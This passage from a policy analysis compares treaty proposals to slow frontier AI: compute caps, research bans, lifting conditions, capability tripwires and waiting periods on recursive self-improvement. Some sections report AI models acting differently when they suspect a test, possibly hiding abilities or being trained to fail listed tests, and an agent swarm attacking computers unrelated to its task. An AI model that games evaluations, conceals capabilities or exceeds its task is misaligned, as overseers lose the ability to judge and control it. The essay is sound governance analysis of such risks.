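At the sixfold rate, lowering the cap alone would not solve the problem, because someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could reach the new limit in three weeks. To restore the original two-year margin, the treaty would have to monitor every set of chips more powerful than half an H100, which would include a lot of ordinary computer equipment. After about two and a half years, a training run that nobody has to report would achieve what the treaty was written to prevent.

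The sixfold rate may be too high for developers who have to stay under a cap. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many of the gains appear only in large training runs. Companies that kept increasing their compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers progressed at a rate much closer to that of hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware performance for the same money improves about 1.3 times a year. If capped developers improved only that fast, the cap would have to fall to 5.9 × 10^23 in two years to keep the same effect, which the treaty could easily accommodate.

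However, those figures come from a time when the leading companies could always build a bigger cluster, so they had little reason to look for methods that suit small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on compute could lead researchers to look for such methods, as already happens to some extent in universities. The same would apply to AI systems told to improve themselves on a fixed number of chips.

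The paper also models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Under a cap, researchers could then make discoveries that had no visible effect until the parties raised the cap, when the effect would arrive all at once. Larsen and colleagues have a similar concern about a limit on loss. In both cases, capability tests run under the limit would give little indication of capabilities after it was relaxed.

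### The reply: restrict research as well

Scher and colleagues accept that efficiency gains would undermine the cap, so they propose restricting the research that produces them. They worry more about sudden advances than about the average rate of progress, because steady gains would at least give the parties time to see that the treaty was failing. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. The researchers also fear that an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

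The draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much stronger or much cheaper to train;
- methods for spreading training across many small sites, or for evading the compute limits in other ways;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning it may continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. If a researcher accidentally discovered something prohibited, national authorities would need a secure place to report and contain it.

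Scher's later paper examines whether anyone could check compliance with such a ban, and some of its evidence is discouraging. About half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 came from work on fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Both figures are also below the draft treaty's limits of sixteen H100s and 10^22 FLOP, so a researcher could have developed about half of these innovations without owning a chip that needed monitoring or starting a run that needed approval.

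Other evidence is more encouraging. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas, which would make it easier to spot. The necessary skills are also rare. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies and think a few hundred of them matter most. Inspectors could interview many of these people and track where they work.

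Scher lists 28 measures, five of which are not verification in the usual sense. Whistleblowing comes first among the measures aimed at secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for paying whistleblowers. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Resident auditors could watch the work inside known AI companies, while an AI system searched the code for forbidden methods. The system would report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets, but the parties would have to trust it and be sure that it had access to all the code.

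Scher guesses informally that a legal ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. Suppose effort fell to 10%, and the yearly gain in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell in proportion. A sixfold yearly gain would shrink to about 20%, and after two years the cap would need to fall only to 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is probably too optimistic, because research usually has diminishing returns, so cutting effort by 90% should slow progress by less than 90%. If the logarithmic gain only halved, the cap would still have to fall by a factor of six in two years.

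Automation is a bigger difficulty, because counting researchers works only while people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect, and AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people. The draft treaty lets companies keep running their existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's finding that AI was probably behind most of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that this is no longer true. An agreement signed now would need a way to check what permitted models are being used for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

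The research limits are still worth having because they would end open work at the large companies, where most progress now happens and where inspectors could see it. But a small group might still make a discovery as important as the transformer, and an emergency trigger has to cover that case.

### A jump below the cap

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the legal maximum, and it turns out to be as capable as a model that once took 10^26 FLOP. Under the draft, monitors who notice this during training can pause the run. If they find out afterwards, the technical body can test the model and use the results to help decide whether to revise the limits. The Director-General could lower the cap to 10^23 FLOP the same day, which would stop other developers from repeating the run.

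The result might also be evidence of cheating. One of Scher's 28 measures is to test models for unexplained capability gains, since a model that is too capable for its compute suggests that someone has used forbidden research. Inspectors could then look for the method in the training code. A general index such as the ECI would work for this test if the parties recorded a forecast for each level of compute.

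The draft lacks a clear rule for the finished model. The technical body can pause training, but it has no power to take a model out of use unless the model counts as superintelligence. The Director-General could perhaps achieve part of this by declaring that AI research done with the model is forbidden. Miotti's treaty would address the problem more directly by requiring governments to prepare and test plans both for stopping a training run and for withdrawing access to a model already in use.

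Testing is also optional in the MIRI draft, and it covers only declared training. A jump in a run below 10^22 FLOP would be discovered only through intelligence gathering, a whistleblower, or someone's use of the model. New ways of prompting an old model could also produce a jump without any training. Scher and colleagues mention this possibility and want the technical body to track such methods, but a compute limit cannot prevent their use.

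Three changes would make the draft much better at handling surprises. Testing should be compulsory for every model trained in the middle band. The power to pause should also cover the use of a model. Because a fixed cap grows weaker every year, the cap should fall automatically by an agreed factor unless the parties vote to keep it unchanged. At present, a government that wants a weaker treaty only has to block each proposal to lower the cap.

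Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the draft in conference proceedings in July, under the same title, and still judged that it would be sufficient "if implemented today". But if efficiency rose sixfold in the year after the first version appeared, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which the draft allows, would now produce a more capable model than gpt-oss-120B, which took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Even at the threefold rate, it would match DeepSeek-V3.

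### When a limit should end

The draft has no expiry date, and its articles do not state what would justify lifting the cap. The accompanying report suggests some conditions, such as a record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) over several years, wide agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls against misuse. Miotti would let an international agency lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. Neither explains how rival governments would agree that a condition had been met.

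*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes up that question. It assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a compute cap like MIRI's and would raise it in steps. It also assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, so countries comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Existing treaties offer little guidance on how to lift such a cap. Finke examined the major agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that sets out the conditions under which its purpose would be achieved and it would end. Their exit provisions mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

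A good lifting condition, in Finke's view, has four properties:

- **Accuracy.** The parties meet the condition only if the danger has really fallen, even when companies work hard to meet it on paper or someone tries to keep the limit in place for other reasons.
- **Verifiability.** Everyone can tell whether the parties have met it, from evidence that all of them trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty.** A government that changes its mind about the risks has some way out.
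- **Precedent.** Earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether lifting the cap would be safe. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments willing to sign such a treaty would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The paper rates seven possible conditions for lifting the cap.

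| Candidate | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lifting condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
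| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Some of these ratings are generous. An absence of incidents scores high on verifiability, yet Finke acknowledges that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Its accuracy rating is medium, although a period without incidents under a cap is weak evidence about models that the cap prevented anyone from building. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

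If the cap had a fixed time limit, developers who expected it to lapse would prepare for that date, and there could be a rush of large training runs on the day it expired. A single global project would end the race between companies, but it would require an unusual degree of cooperation. If the treaty named a country whose participation was essential, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

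Progress in preparedness is the only candidate with a high rating for accuracy. It covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with more capable AI, but it is hard to measure. A council of experts could judge the overall risk, but governments might disagree with its view of which risks matter most. A narrower test would be easier to check, but its result could mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have raised its cap because of a defence that soon failed.

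Finke recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for lifting it. The conditions would have to deal with AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree to them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before they knew what measures they needed, though that convention imposed no binding cuts in the meantime. Finke argues that a few years under a cap would also show how it affects safety research.

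The recommendation sensibly allows for how little anyone knows, but it leaves the hardest negotiation until just before a deadline, and the cap expires if the parties do not agree. A government that prefers no limits could therefore reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. Keeping the cap in place until the parties agreed on how to lift it would remove the incentive to stall, but it would also make governments more reluctant to sign.

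Efficiency gains also weaken a fixed cap. A sixfold gain each year multiplies to nearly 7,800 over five years, so a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP would then allow what once took almost 8 × 10^27. Even at threefold a year, the factor is 243. Finke recognises that a compute cap slows AI development without stopping it. Unless the parties lower the cap in the meantime, it could lose most of its effect while they spend five years debating when to relax it.

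The two proposals also differ on how quickly a country may leave. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Finke suggests four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members would be free to respond before a country outside the treaty could finish building one. MIRI's longer period gives the remaining members time to ensure that the departing country cannot get ahead. The longer period is better if outsiders can't get enough chips. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

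Finke also raises the possibility of restricting dangerous abilities directly, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself and spread without help. Such a limit would not need lifting as methods improved, because it would never have applied to safe models. But it would depend on tests that developers cannot game, and Finke does not think such tests exist yet.

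## Proposals to pause development when warning signs appear

An agreement could instead require developers to pause only when a model shows a dangerous ability or comes close to it. Governments could sign without agreeing on how near the danger is. One that expects dangerous models soon would get protection, while one that thinks they are decades away would expect to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky made this case for if-then commitments by companies in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, and others have since applied the idea to states. The bargain is less even between rivals, because a government that is behind in AI will expect any pause to affect the leader first. That gives it a reason to want sensitive tripwires whatever it thinks of the danger.

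### Tripwires and limit evals

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six tripwires. For each, it outlined a "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so.

| Tripwire capability | Limit eval |
|---|---|
| Guiding a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of equal difficulty |
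| Raising a mid-level state weapons programme to the standard of a top team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
| Raising a mid-level state's cyber operations to the standard of the best intelligence services | Cyber experts attack the systems of organisations that have agreed to it |
| Finding valuable software vulnerabilities dramatically faster | Vulnerability researchers see how much faster they work with the model |
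| Making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper | Persuasion experts try to beat the lowest known cost per changed vote |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | The model does real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress |

Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also required that the protections be difficult to implement, since a company can adopt easy ones without waiting for a tripwire. He called his list of tripwires a sketch and disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. The last tripwire closely resembles the research-acceleration threshold that Anthropic now uses.

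His weapons example involves a person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer must then secure the model against misuse and theft, or stop.

The limit eval replaces the weapon with something harmless. Evaluators recruit novices and split them into two groups. One group has the model, search engines and textbooks, and the other has only the search engines and textbooks. Both groups attempt laboratory work that resembles the hardest stages of the real task, for example with a pathogen that cannot spread between people. For more advanced weapons, Karnofsky points to the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had recently finished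 their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

Suppose 29 novices work with the model. If all of them fail, evaluators can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 10%. If seven or more succeed, evaluators can be equally confident that it is above 10%. With one to six successes, evaluators can't reach either conclusion with that confidence, so an agreement would have to state which to assume. Karnofsky argues that once a model does well on a limit eval, there is no practical way left to find out whether it could cause real harm, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that it could.

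Limit evals are slow and expensive, so evaluators would run cheaper tests first. These can use any task that a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval. A model that does badly on the cheaper test probably doesn't need the limit eval. If it does well, the limit eval could still take months, and a treaty would need an interim rule. A short restriction on the model's use, which lapses if the limit eval finds no danger, seems reasonable.

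Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold for long under commercial pressure. He suggested that early ones include an escape clause releasing a company if a rival outside the scheme came close to building a more capable model. That clause is sensible for a single company, but it means the commitment may fail when competition is fiercest. He thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

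### Why passing a hard test proves more than failing it

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a minimum for what a model can do but not a maximum. Completing a hard, realistic task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability the testers did not bring out. *Safety by Measurement*, a literature review by Grey and Segerie (2025), likewise found that benchmarks often fail to establish true upper limits.

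Karnofsky's point that failing an easy test is reassuring while passing one proves little is also true. The two points are compatible because easy and hard tests produce different errors. In the invented figures below, evaluators start with a 30% estimate that a model has a dangerous ability, and the last two columns show what their estimate should be after the test.

| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance of the ability after a failure |
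|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic trial | 60% | 2% | 93% | 15% |
| Easy quiz | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy quiz, model performs below its ability | 70% | 50% | 38% | 20% |

Hardly any model passes the realistic trial by luck, so a pass nearly proves that the model is capable. Failing the easy quiz is good evidence that a model is not capable, but only while nearly every capable model passes it. If a quarter of the capable models that would have passed fail instead, the chance that a model that failed is actually capable rises from 4% to 20%.

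Poor elicitation is one reason a capable model might fail a test. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through better prompts, extra training or more tools. It takes skilled people and time, and a developer that would have to pause if its model did well has little reason to try hard. Somebody may also find a better method after the test, when the model is already in use.

Saturation also removes the reassurance. Once frontier models pass all the easy tests, those tests can't rule anything out, and evaluators have to rely on hard ones, where a failure is less informative.

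Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), co-written by UK government researchers, notes that this can distort results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it thinks the situation is a simulation without consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 9% of transcripts. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Even so, in one episode the model reasoned that the scene was a simulated test in which it should perhaps refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

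Most of this evidence concerns how models behave. It is weaker on whether they hide what they can do, but that possibility still matters for a pause. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that DeepMind's tests could not distinguish a model that lacked an ability from one that had it but did not use it.

An agreement should therefore treat a pass on a realistic capability test as enough to start a pause, but a later failure by the same model or a modified version should not be enough to end it. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, judged that capability tests were not on track to play the role people expected of them. That role is hardest to fill when a test has to show that a model is safe.

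### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and combined parts of them into a treaty that would pause a model's development if public evaluators found its risk unacceptable. Scholefield and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, which first proposed the idea in 2024.

The treaty uses training compute to determine which models to audit. Scholefield and colleagues give no figure, but the lowest thresholds in the proposals they reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Government AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AISI, would set and revise the threshold and could add other measures. The treaty only requires audits above its threshold, whereas the MIRI draft bans training above its compute cap, so a low threshold would do much less economic harm than a low cap. The treaty would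 ideally cover both military and civilian models. It makes no exception for a joint international laboratory, though several other proposals would let such a laboratory build models that companies may not.

The safety institutes or other public bodies would test each covered model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. They would have access to some or all of its inner workings. With full access, they could read its weights and train it further, which should help them draw out its capabilities. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, including whether staff take safety seriously. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use.

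The rule for halting development has a gap. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk from misuse, loss of control or another malfunction, but states must ensure a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Suppose a model shows no dangerous capabilities in any test, but the evaluators suspect that they elicited its capabilities poorly. The rule would not require a pause, even though they are not convinced that the model is safe, because they have not found it dangerous. Failing to find a dangerous capability is weak evidence that a model lacks it, so many frontier models would probably fall into this gap.

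The sources that Scholefield and colleagues review disagree on who must supply the evidence. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and recommends working backwards from a test convincing enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as in other high-risk industries, but accept that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The treaty does not require a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level, but it lets institutes ask for one. In doubtful cases, a better rule might be a short pause while evaluators run a harder test, with a decision due on a fixed date.

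It is also unclear who decides when institutes disagree. The proposal describes an international network with authority to pause development, but it has no voting rule. Security clearances may mean that only an institute in the developer's own country can examine a model closely, so the others would have to accept its results. China had no official national institute when the paper appeared, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. Each state would then enforce the pause against its own companies. The United States could therefore control both the finding on an American model and the response to it, and China could do the same for a Chinese model. The provisions do not state what would allow a paused developer to resume.

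A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary objected, more basically, that leading states rarely give up an advantage, citing the climate negotiations. Scholefield and colleagues partly concede this. They think people may respond only after concrete harm, and they want governments to build auditing and reporting capacity in the meantime. They also cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement, and they consider trade one of the two most promising incentives for joining.

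### Wagman's proposal to agree when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on signs that AI is close to being able to copy itself, evade oversight or help cause a biological catastrophe, and on which development steps must slow or stop when those signs appear. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two governments cannot agree on a permanent speed limit or on the values AI should serve, but that neither would benefit from AI with these abilities. Wagman previously chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets standards against money laundering.

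Her article offers five examples of such signs.

| Warning sign | Can anyone measure it today? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI does rapidly more AI research by itself | Partly, with access to the company | Each company decides what counts as work that AI leads |
| AI makes more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests | Partly | Evaluators can count only the attempts they catch |
| Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities | Fairly well for cyber, roughly for biology | Models outgrow cyber ranges, and realistic biology trials are slow |
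| Use of compute or AI chips rises unusually fast | Roughly, even from outside | Developers need less compute each year for the same ability |
| Developers adopt practices that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing | Only by inspection | There is no agreed scale |

Compute is the easiest of these indicators for a rival government to estimate, but probably the least informative. Test manipulation is hard to interpret, because a fall in detected attempts could mean that models have become more honest or that they have become better at avoiding detection.

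Wagman argues that development should slow when a dangerous ability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. If evaluators expect models to reach a tripwire in nine months, and developers need twelve months to prepare the protections, the parties should slow development now. If the protections need only six months, development can continue. Comparing the two forecasts is more useful than looking at a capability score alone because it lets a developer avoid a pause by preparing early. However, both forecasts would be uncertain, and companies would be tempted to promise protections sooner than they could deliver them. Wagman does not give thresholds or name a body that would decide.

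The political outlook for such proposals is discouraging. In September, Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quoted David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejecting any comparison with the Cold War: "we don't have trust and we can't verify." Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reported that Trump had dismissed a slowdown and that Chinese state media saw the idea as a ploy to hold China back. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the paper that concrete steps might need an accident or crisis first.

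Wagman replies that verification need not be perfect if cheating is likely enough to be discovered and the consequences are serious enough. Her belief that the two countries could agree about catastrophic risks also has some support. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that safety frameworks in several countries call for testing models for the same four dangers before release. Countries that test for the same dangers may still not accept a rival's results, but negotiators would have a list to start from.

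### Making cheating costly

More than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow FATF's 40 Recommendations. According to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026), they assess one another periodically, and those that fall short risk being put on a "grey list", which can deter investment and make banking with other economies more expensive. Much of the penalty therefore comes from banks and investors protecting their own interests, and no Security Council vote is needed.

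Wagman drew on this system in an earlier article, *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (2026). She prefers it to nuclear arms control as a model because AI development, like banking, relies on private companies and commercial infrastructure. Governments would start with shared norms and turn them into criteria about outcomes, since rules about technical processes could be obsolete within months. Independent panels with members from government and industry would assess both states and companies. Those that complied would gain trust, market access and cooperation, while those that did not would face rising costs. A US–China understanding would be essential, but she thinks only a broader coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

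A government that weighs only costs and benefits will cheat if

G > p × L,

where G is what it gains by cheating, p is the chance that others detect it and L is what it loses if they do. With a 25% chance of detection, the loss has to be more than four times the gain. With an 80% chance, 1.25 times is enough. Better detection therefore allows much milder penalties. The difficulty is G. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government that really believes this will not be put off by dearer loans or lost exports.

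A country's size also affects whether others can penalise it. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported this month that FATF and two other bodies had found US anti-money-laundering rules falling short. Peer reviewers can evidently criticise a great power, but it is much less clear that other countries could shut out American banks without serious harm to themselves. They would have the same problem with the leading American AI companies.

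A large enough group of buyers might be able to pressure companies to pause development. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members to open their combined markets only to companies that accept safety tests and independent audits. The pressure would be less direct when a company uses a model only for its own research, because there is no sale to block. But the company normally sells other models and could lose that income.

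Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Foreign Affairs essay in Greek translation, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI at present and proposes a standards body modelled on those that govern global finance. Such a body could form sooner than a treaty organisation, but its periodic reviews of whole countries would be too slow to catch a capability jump. They would be better suited to checking that each country has working evaluators, protects whistleblowers and reports on time. The trigger would need a separate, much faster procedure.

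### Precise tripwires and broad ones

All three proposals require a decision about how precisely to describe the danger. Company policies in 2024 used phrases such as "significantly enabling a non-expert" (Google DeepMind) and "meaningfully improved assistance" (OpenAI). Karnofsky found such wording workable at the time, because models did so badly on easy tests that they were far from the tripwire under most interpretations. As models improve, different interpretations lead to different conclusions about whether a model has crossed the tripwire. This happened in the dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed its acceleration threshold, even though the two sides were on good terms. Rival governments would each choose the interpretation that suited them. The phrase "unacceptable risk" in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty is even vaguer than the wording of the company policies.

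A precise tripwire prevents some disputes but creates other problems. If the treaty names a test, a developer can train a model to do badly on it, or stop just below the score that would trigger a pause. The test can also become outdated. Testers may discover that a different ability matters more, or society may become safer. Karnofsky notes that tight controls on DNA synthesis could block some weapons even if a model gave expert advice. A fixed tripwire would then halt development over an ability that had become much less dangerous.

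Karnofsky pairs each tripwire, which describes a danger in general terms, with a limit eval, a test that shows what level of ability he has in mind. Wagman relies on experts to apply criteria about outcomes, while Scholefield and colleagues let the safety institutes revise the threshold. The expert panels would adapt more quickly, but they would attract political pressure, since a government that dislikes a finding can try to change the panel.

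The most workable treaty would probably describe each danger broadly in its main text and list specific tests in an annex. The emergency measure would start when a model passed a listed test. Evaluators could also put other evidence to a vote, in case a developer had trained its model to fail the listed tests, much as the International Health Regulations let officials report an outbreak they cannot yet name. The test questions would have to stay secret, and the technical body would need the power to replace tests that no longer work without every party's consent. Otherwise a government could protect its own developers by refusing to update the annex.

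## Waiting periods and speed limits for every new frontier model

Tripwires depend on tests, and a government or company that dislikes a result can dispute the test. A waiting period avoids much of that argument because it starts whenever a developer finishes a new frontier model, whether or not anyone thinks it is dangerous. For a set number of days, the developer may not use the model to help build stronger ones, which gives evaluators time to study it first.

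*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides the ways of slowing AI into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. MIRI's compute cap is an input limit, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty is a safety gate. A waiting period is a speed limit because it restricts how fast one advance can lead to the next. Leicht wants governments to prepare all three. He warns that if politicians become alarmed by the pace of AI before anyone has worked out a good way to slow it, they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab.

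### From the June call to the November essay

According to *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thought in January 2026 that it was basically impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which argued that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarises the report as a call for the leading labs to slow down or temporarily pause. Anthropic pledged to do so only if every rival did the same.

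The company also promised to spend the following months bringing together governments, researchers and competitors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share listing a few days earlier, which made some researchers suspicious of its motives.

AI workers followed at the end of July with a petition to pace AI development. The ChinaTalk podcast *ModelTalk* later discussed what pacing might mean. Nathan Lambert, a regular on the show, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the idea of pacing to a pause.

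Amodei (2026) published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with China.

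Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been pointless because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. Current models are much more informative, and he believes even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, but The New Indian Express points out that none of them named a rate. President Trump rejected the idea.

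Amodei (2026) was more specific in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. He proposed a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general power to pace the frontier. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What the waiting period would forbid

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's reasoning for the speed limit. AI companies have used AI in small ways for years, for instance to write code that filters training data, and Amodei sees no need to stop that. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human involved or able to follow. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it. He intends the waiting period to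 separate the first kind of use from the second.

| | Anthropic's own rule | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Models covered | New models that advance the frontier | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" |
| Forbidden use | Research to make future models more capable | The same |
| Permitted use | Alignment, security and other safety work | Work that does not make future models more capable |
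| Who can lengthen it | Anthropic | A qualified agency, substantially if needed |

Anthropic describes its rule as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reports that the company may increase the number of days over time.

A waiting period still depends on a measure of capability, because somebody has to decide which models are "significantly" better. To stop a developer from avoiding the wait through a series of small improvements, the law could require comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed its wait.

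Another solution is to restrict the use of models by age. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a "deployment lag" under which a company may do AI research only with models that are at least a certain number of months old. The rule would not require anyone to score models, but it would also delay trivial updates. The post distinguishes lags that apply only inside the developer from lags that also cover outside users. Under an internal lag, a rival lab could rent the new model and use it for research before its developer was allowed to.

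The agency's power to extend the wait also needs more detail. An extension would be an emergency measure, so the parties would have to agree on what evidence justifies it. Fourteen days is too short to gather much evidence. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within ninety days but not sixty. AISI published its cyber results about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators who already work inside the company might need less time.

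### How much a wait slows the loop

A developer loses less than the full waiting period, because its researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes AI research k times as fast as the previous one did. In a wait of W days, the old model does what the new one would have done in W/k days, so the delay is

W − W/k = W(1 − 1/k).

A 90-day wait delays research by about eight days if the new model speeds research up by only 10%, and by 60 days if it triples the speed. The rule's most attractive feature as a response to capability jumps is that the delay grows with the size of the jump, even if nobody has measured it.

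To see the effect over several models, assume that:

- the current model has finished its wait, and with its help the next model takes 180 days;
- each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before;
- every new model requires the same amount of research;
- researchers always use the best model that has completed its wait.

| Waiting period | Sixth new model finished | Delay | Time between fifth and sixth models |
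|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 493 | None | 24 days |
| 14 days | Day 516 | 23 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | Day 584 | 92 days | 38 days |
| 90 days | Day 623 | 131 days | 47 days |

Under the 90-day rule, the developer finishes the fourth model before the third has completed its wait, so the third is never used to help build the fourth. Under the 60-day rule, this first happens with the fifth model. A 14-day wait slows each step slightly, but every model in this example can still be used to help build the next.

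The example exaggerates the speed of the loop. Without a waiting period, the times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of models would arrive by day 540, which is impossible. Real training runs take time however good the researchers are, and each advance is probably harder to find than the last.

Lifland's estimates, from a more detailed model, are similar in size. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

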